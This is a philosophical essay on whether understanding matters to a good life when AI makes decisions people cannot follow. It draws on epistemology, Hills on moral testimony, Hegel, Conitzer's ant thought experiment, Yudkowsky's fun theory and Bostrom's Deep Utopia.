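Comparing two lives that feel the same has another weakness, which philosophers call the freebie problem. Nobody can be certain that only pleasure matters, and the real life feels just as good, so even a person who is almost sure of hedonism should choose it. Similarly, someone who picks Aldmoor may see only a small chance that understanding matters. To find out how much she values it, we would have to ask what she would give up for it.

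### Knowing that and understanding why

Philosophers who study knowledge have asked why people would rather understand something than merely know it. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, borrows an example from Duncan Pritchard. A man comes home to find that his house has burned down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring was the cause. He now knows why it burned, in the sense that he can state the cause. But if he cannot see how faulty wiring could start a fire, he does not understand why it burned.

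One reason to want more than someone's word is that a mind that understands reflects the world more deeply. A student can gain a true belief by learning from a teacher that force equals mass times acceleration. If she also understands the law, she can work out that the same push will give a cart half the acceleration if its mass doubles. As Grimm puts it, the structure of the world now informs her mind.

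According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is worth more than its parts, such as truth and justification, but that knowledge is not. He later connected its value to curiosity in *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding* (2013). In Grimm's version of this idea, understanding is valuable because it satisfies a natural desire to make sense of things. Grimm then raises two doubts. First, perhaps people want to make sense of the world because doing so is good, and not the other way round. Second, people who believe in astrology also feel that everything has fallen into place, but they want their account to be true. Lindmoor could give its residents that feeling with a false explanation, but Grimm thinks most inquirers want more than the feeling.

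Pritchard proposed that understanding is an achievement, and that achievements are worth pursuing for their own sake. A visitor to Chicago can learn where a skyscraper is by asking a local, who deserves most of the credit for the visitor's knowledge. But Pritchard thinks the visitor would have to do significant mental work himself to understand something. Grimm answers that a homeowner who knows a little about electricity could understand the fire as soon as the chief explained it, even though the chief did nearly all the work. Whiting's *Epistemic value and achievement* also argues against Pritchard's account. If understanding is valuable because it takes effort, a good AI tutor in Aldmoor could make understanding the budget less valuable by making it easy.

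These arguments compare understanding something with merely knowing it, and they judge both as ways of grasping the truth, so they don't show that understanding makes a person's life better overall. Grimm points out that understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another may be worth less than knowing that God exists, if God does exist. Understanding why one bus route closed may matter no more than understanding why the feather fell as it did. How one's own society works is more likely to be worth understanding. Grimm also sees more reason to doubt that people value understanding for purely intellectual reasons than that they value it for practical ones.

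### Doing right for one's own reasons

Moral understanding may be harder to do without. Alison Hills set out an influential account of it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Suppose an AI adviser tells a nurse that it would be wrong to hide a diagnosis from a frightened patient. The nurse trusts the adviser and rightly tells the patient the truth. The next patient has asked not to hear bad news, and the nurse doesn't know whether that makes a difference, because the nurse doesn't understand why hiding the first diagnosis would have been wrong.

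*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes what the nurse lacks as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the judgment from the reasons, and the reasons from the judgment, in this case and in similar ones. People have to practice to gain these abilities, because being told that an act is wrong does not usually pass them on, just as a description of swimming does not teach anyone to swim.

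Hills thinks this matters because good people do the right thing for the right reasons. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of duty with one who does so because it is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes honesty right, so in her view his action has no moral worth. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass".

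Critics think Hills asks too much. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine on his doctor's advice can do the right thing for the right reason, and so can someone who follows moral advice. Karen Jones describes Peter, a man who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing subtle cases of it. In her view, he should believe the women who point it out, even when he can't see what they see. Hills agrees that some people should trust others in this way, and concludes only that doing so is usually less than ideal. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony provides at most knowledge, not understanding, but argues that there is no reason to think people would understand more by ignoring it.

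Another objection is that Hills puts too much weight on explanation. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why personal experience matters so much to moral understanding. On this view, a nurse who was once a frightened patient might know what to do without being able to say why.

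On either account, the adviser cannot have moral understanding for the nurse, however good its advice. This is the clearest reason to prefer Aldmoor, but it applies only to decisions people take part in. A minister who signs a budget that favors a swimming pool over a bus route should be able to say why that is fair. But a passenger who had no say in the budget can be kind to her brother, and understand why she should be, without knowing how it was drawn up.

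### Achievement and being at home

People also want to achieve things, and understanding is part of achieving them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as competently bringing something about despite marked difficulty. Competence, in her account, includes knowing enough about how one's actions produce the result. So a finance minister who signs a budget that halves waiting times, without knowing enough about how it does so, has not achieved the shorter waits.

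But Aldmoor's minister hasn't achieved them either, because AI did the work there too. She may have achieved an understanding of the budget, if that was difficult. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, begins with the examples of running a marathon and writing a novel, which people in both regions can do. Achievement therefore gives people a reason to keep doing difficult things themselves, but those things need not include understanding the budget.

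In *Hegel's Social Philosophy* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon asks what it takes for people to be at home in their social world. On his reading of Hegel, the world must first be a home in fact, which means that its family life, economy and state allow people to realize themselves both as individuals and as members of society. People must also understand that their world allows this. Hegel thought many of his contemporaries felt like strangers in a world that was already a home, and he wanted philosophy to reconcile them to it by showing why its institutions were good.

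Lindmoor's residents could be in a similar position. They might feel like guests in an excellent hotel, who get everything they ask for without knowing how the hotel is run. Hegel's remedy would be to explain their institutions to them, but nobody could explain the budget.

How much this matters depends on how detailed the explanation has to be. Hegel did not expect citizens to follow every decision their government made. A resident who knows what the budget is for, who can change it and how well it works may understand enough to feel at home. On this reading, it matters more that Lindmoor's residents can understand its constitution than its bus timetable.

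### Why nothing may be missing

People who would rather live in Aldmoor may not believe that Lindmoor is safe. In ordinary life, a system that nobody understands could go wrong without warning, and telling people to ignore that danger does not stop them from feeling it. The experience-machine studies found this kind of difficulty, and philosophers were about as prone to it as anyone else. Defenders of Lindmoor can therefore explain the preference for Aldmoor without supposing that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

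Those who think understanding is valuable only as a means can argue that it has been useful for so long that people have come to want it for itself, as a miser wants money he will never spend. This might explain the desire without justifying it. But friendship is useful too, and few people conclude that it is valuable only for the favors friends do each other. People also read about dinosaurs and black holes without expecting to use what they learn, and would be disappointed to find out that the books were wrong. A hedonist can answer that these readers enjoy reading, and a preference theorist can answer that they want the truth, so neither needs to say that understanding is good in itself.

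Many good lives contain little theoretical understanding. A grandmother who raised five children, kept a garden and was loved may never have wondered how a bank works, and it would be absurd to say that her life had gone badly. An objective-list theorist can agree, because a life can be excellent without everything on the list. Someone who never listens to music misses something but may still have a better life than most musicians.

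Lindmoor's residents still understand a great deal. They know how to cook, why their friends quarreled and what happened in the last war, and they can study any subject that people understood before AI took over. But they don't understand the decisions that AI makes. That gap would grow if AI came to run much more of life, or if most new science were beyond people, but they would still understand the old science and one another.

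Zhu and colleagues suggest that if AI eventually did most economically productive work and scientific discovery, understanding could become one of humanity's enduring activities, and societies might pay people to make discoveries understandable. They consider understanding valuable in itself but say it does not override safety, privacy or cost.

### Ten thousand lives a year

Suppose a country of 50 million people has to choose between two ways of diagnosing disease. Doctors understand one, while the other is opaque but saves 10,000 more lives a year and is otherwise just as safe. Choosing the method that doctors understand would give the average person an extra 1-in-5,000 chance of dying each year, or about 1 in 100 over 50 years.

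Some people might accept that risk for themselves, as mountaineers accept larger ones for a view. A patient who asks for the older test has a good claim to it. The government would find it much harder to justify refusing everyone the opaque test, because it would have to tell thousands of families that a relative had died so that doctors could understand a diagnosis. It couldn't cite hidden dangers, since the example assumes there are none.

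The strongest case for refusing the opaque method is that it might be the first of many. If each new method replaced one that people understood, and nobody studied the replacements, a civilization could lose its sciences one at a time. Someone who cares about human excellence over centuries might think this worse than 10,000 deaths a year. But deaths cannot be undone, and the country could prevent them and still pay for the research, because scientists can study a method while hospitals use it, as they did with aspirin.

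The practical choice is then whether to spend money on understanding or on medicine. Governments already make such choices. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, which observes some of the earliest galaxies, cost about $10 billion, and few people thought it wrong to build it while patients went without treatment. This suggests that people value understanding somewhat, though they might value it less if they compared the telescope with the patients directly.

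### What the ants would lose

People could lose even more by refusing help they don't understand if AI became far more intelligent than they are. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this possibility through the imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not understand what an anteater farm is, even if somebody tried to explain it.

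An obvious precaution is to let the humans do only what the ants can understand. Conitzer imagines several versions of this rule, and in each one a fungus reaches the colonies.

| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing predators | They identify the fungus in their spare time, but many colonies collapse |
| Tell the ants things, without acting | They can describe where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection |
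| Take only actions the ants would recognize | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |

In all three cases the ants die of something their helpers might have prevented, and they gain no understanding in return, because they can't grasp infectious disease whatever the humans do. A rule against opaque help protects understanding only when those being helped are able to understand.

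People may be better placed than ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat beyond humans, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with effort and help. He doubts it, noting that people still struggle to understand quantum mechanics intuitively a century after physicists developed it. If he is wrong, it might be worth accepting some delay for help that people can understand more easily.

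Giving the helpers more freedom creates other problems. In one memoir, the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that the humans may not alter, so they fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants. The ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist, though they might have liked to live on some of them, even in slightly different hills. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

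Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such travel would no longer be the ants the council asked about. Preference theories face the same difficulty when they appeal to what fully informed people would want. Lindmoor's honest adviser faces it too, because it can carry out any wish the voters have but cannot ask them to choose between possibilities they are unable to grasp. The two regions might therefore be equal in everything but understanding only while people can understand the important options. Beyond that point, Aldmoor's people would also have more control.

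### Good lives among greater minds

In a series of essays on "fun theory" (2008–2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked what people would want from a future with superintelligence. In *Free to Optimize*, he suggests that it may be better to live in a world whose improved rules people can understand and use to steer their own lives than in one where a godlike being grants their requests. Lindmoor is closer to the second, and its residents might do better if AI made the buses cheap and reliable but left people to plan the routes.

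In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in comfort alongside vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. He thinks the humans have become minor characters in a story about the Minds. He proposes that superintelligences stay out of the areas where people live and compete, or that people have a different emotional makeup, so that being overshadowed would not trouble them. His objection is about status and influence as much as comprehension, since the humans could understand everything the Minds did and still have nothing important to do.

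Yudkowsky also thought that understanding was enjoyable. In *Complex Novelty*, he argues that the fun of learning any one thing runs out, because nobody can have the same insight for the first time twice, but that more intelligent beings have more possible insights ahead of them. He thinks the best response to a world too complicated for people might be to let them gradually become more intelligent. Conitzer sets that option aside to ask how AI could help people as they are now.

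In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be left for people to do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. Even studying might become unnecessary, because a machine could adjust a person's brain so that she understood a subject. She would lose nothing by skipping the lessons if understanding is valuable because of how it reflects the world, but she would lose most of its value if it is valuable as an achievement.

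Bostrom thinks such a world could still offer a great deal. People could take pleasure in beauty and important truths, do things for the sake of doing them, and keep up traditions that require them to take part. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a robot that carried it there would not help her. Someone in Lindmoor could likewise make it her aim to work out part of last year's budget herself. As long as the budget had some pattern that a person could find, the system's answer would not spoil the exercise, just as a crossword is not spoiled because its setter has the solution.
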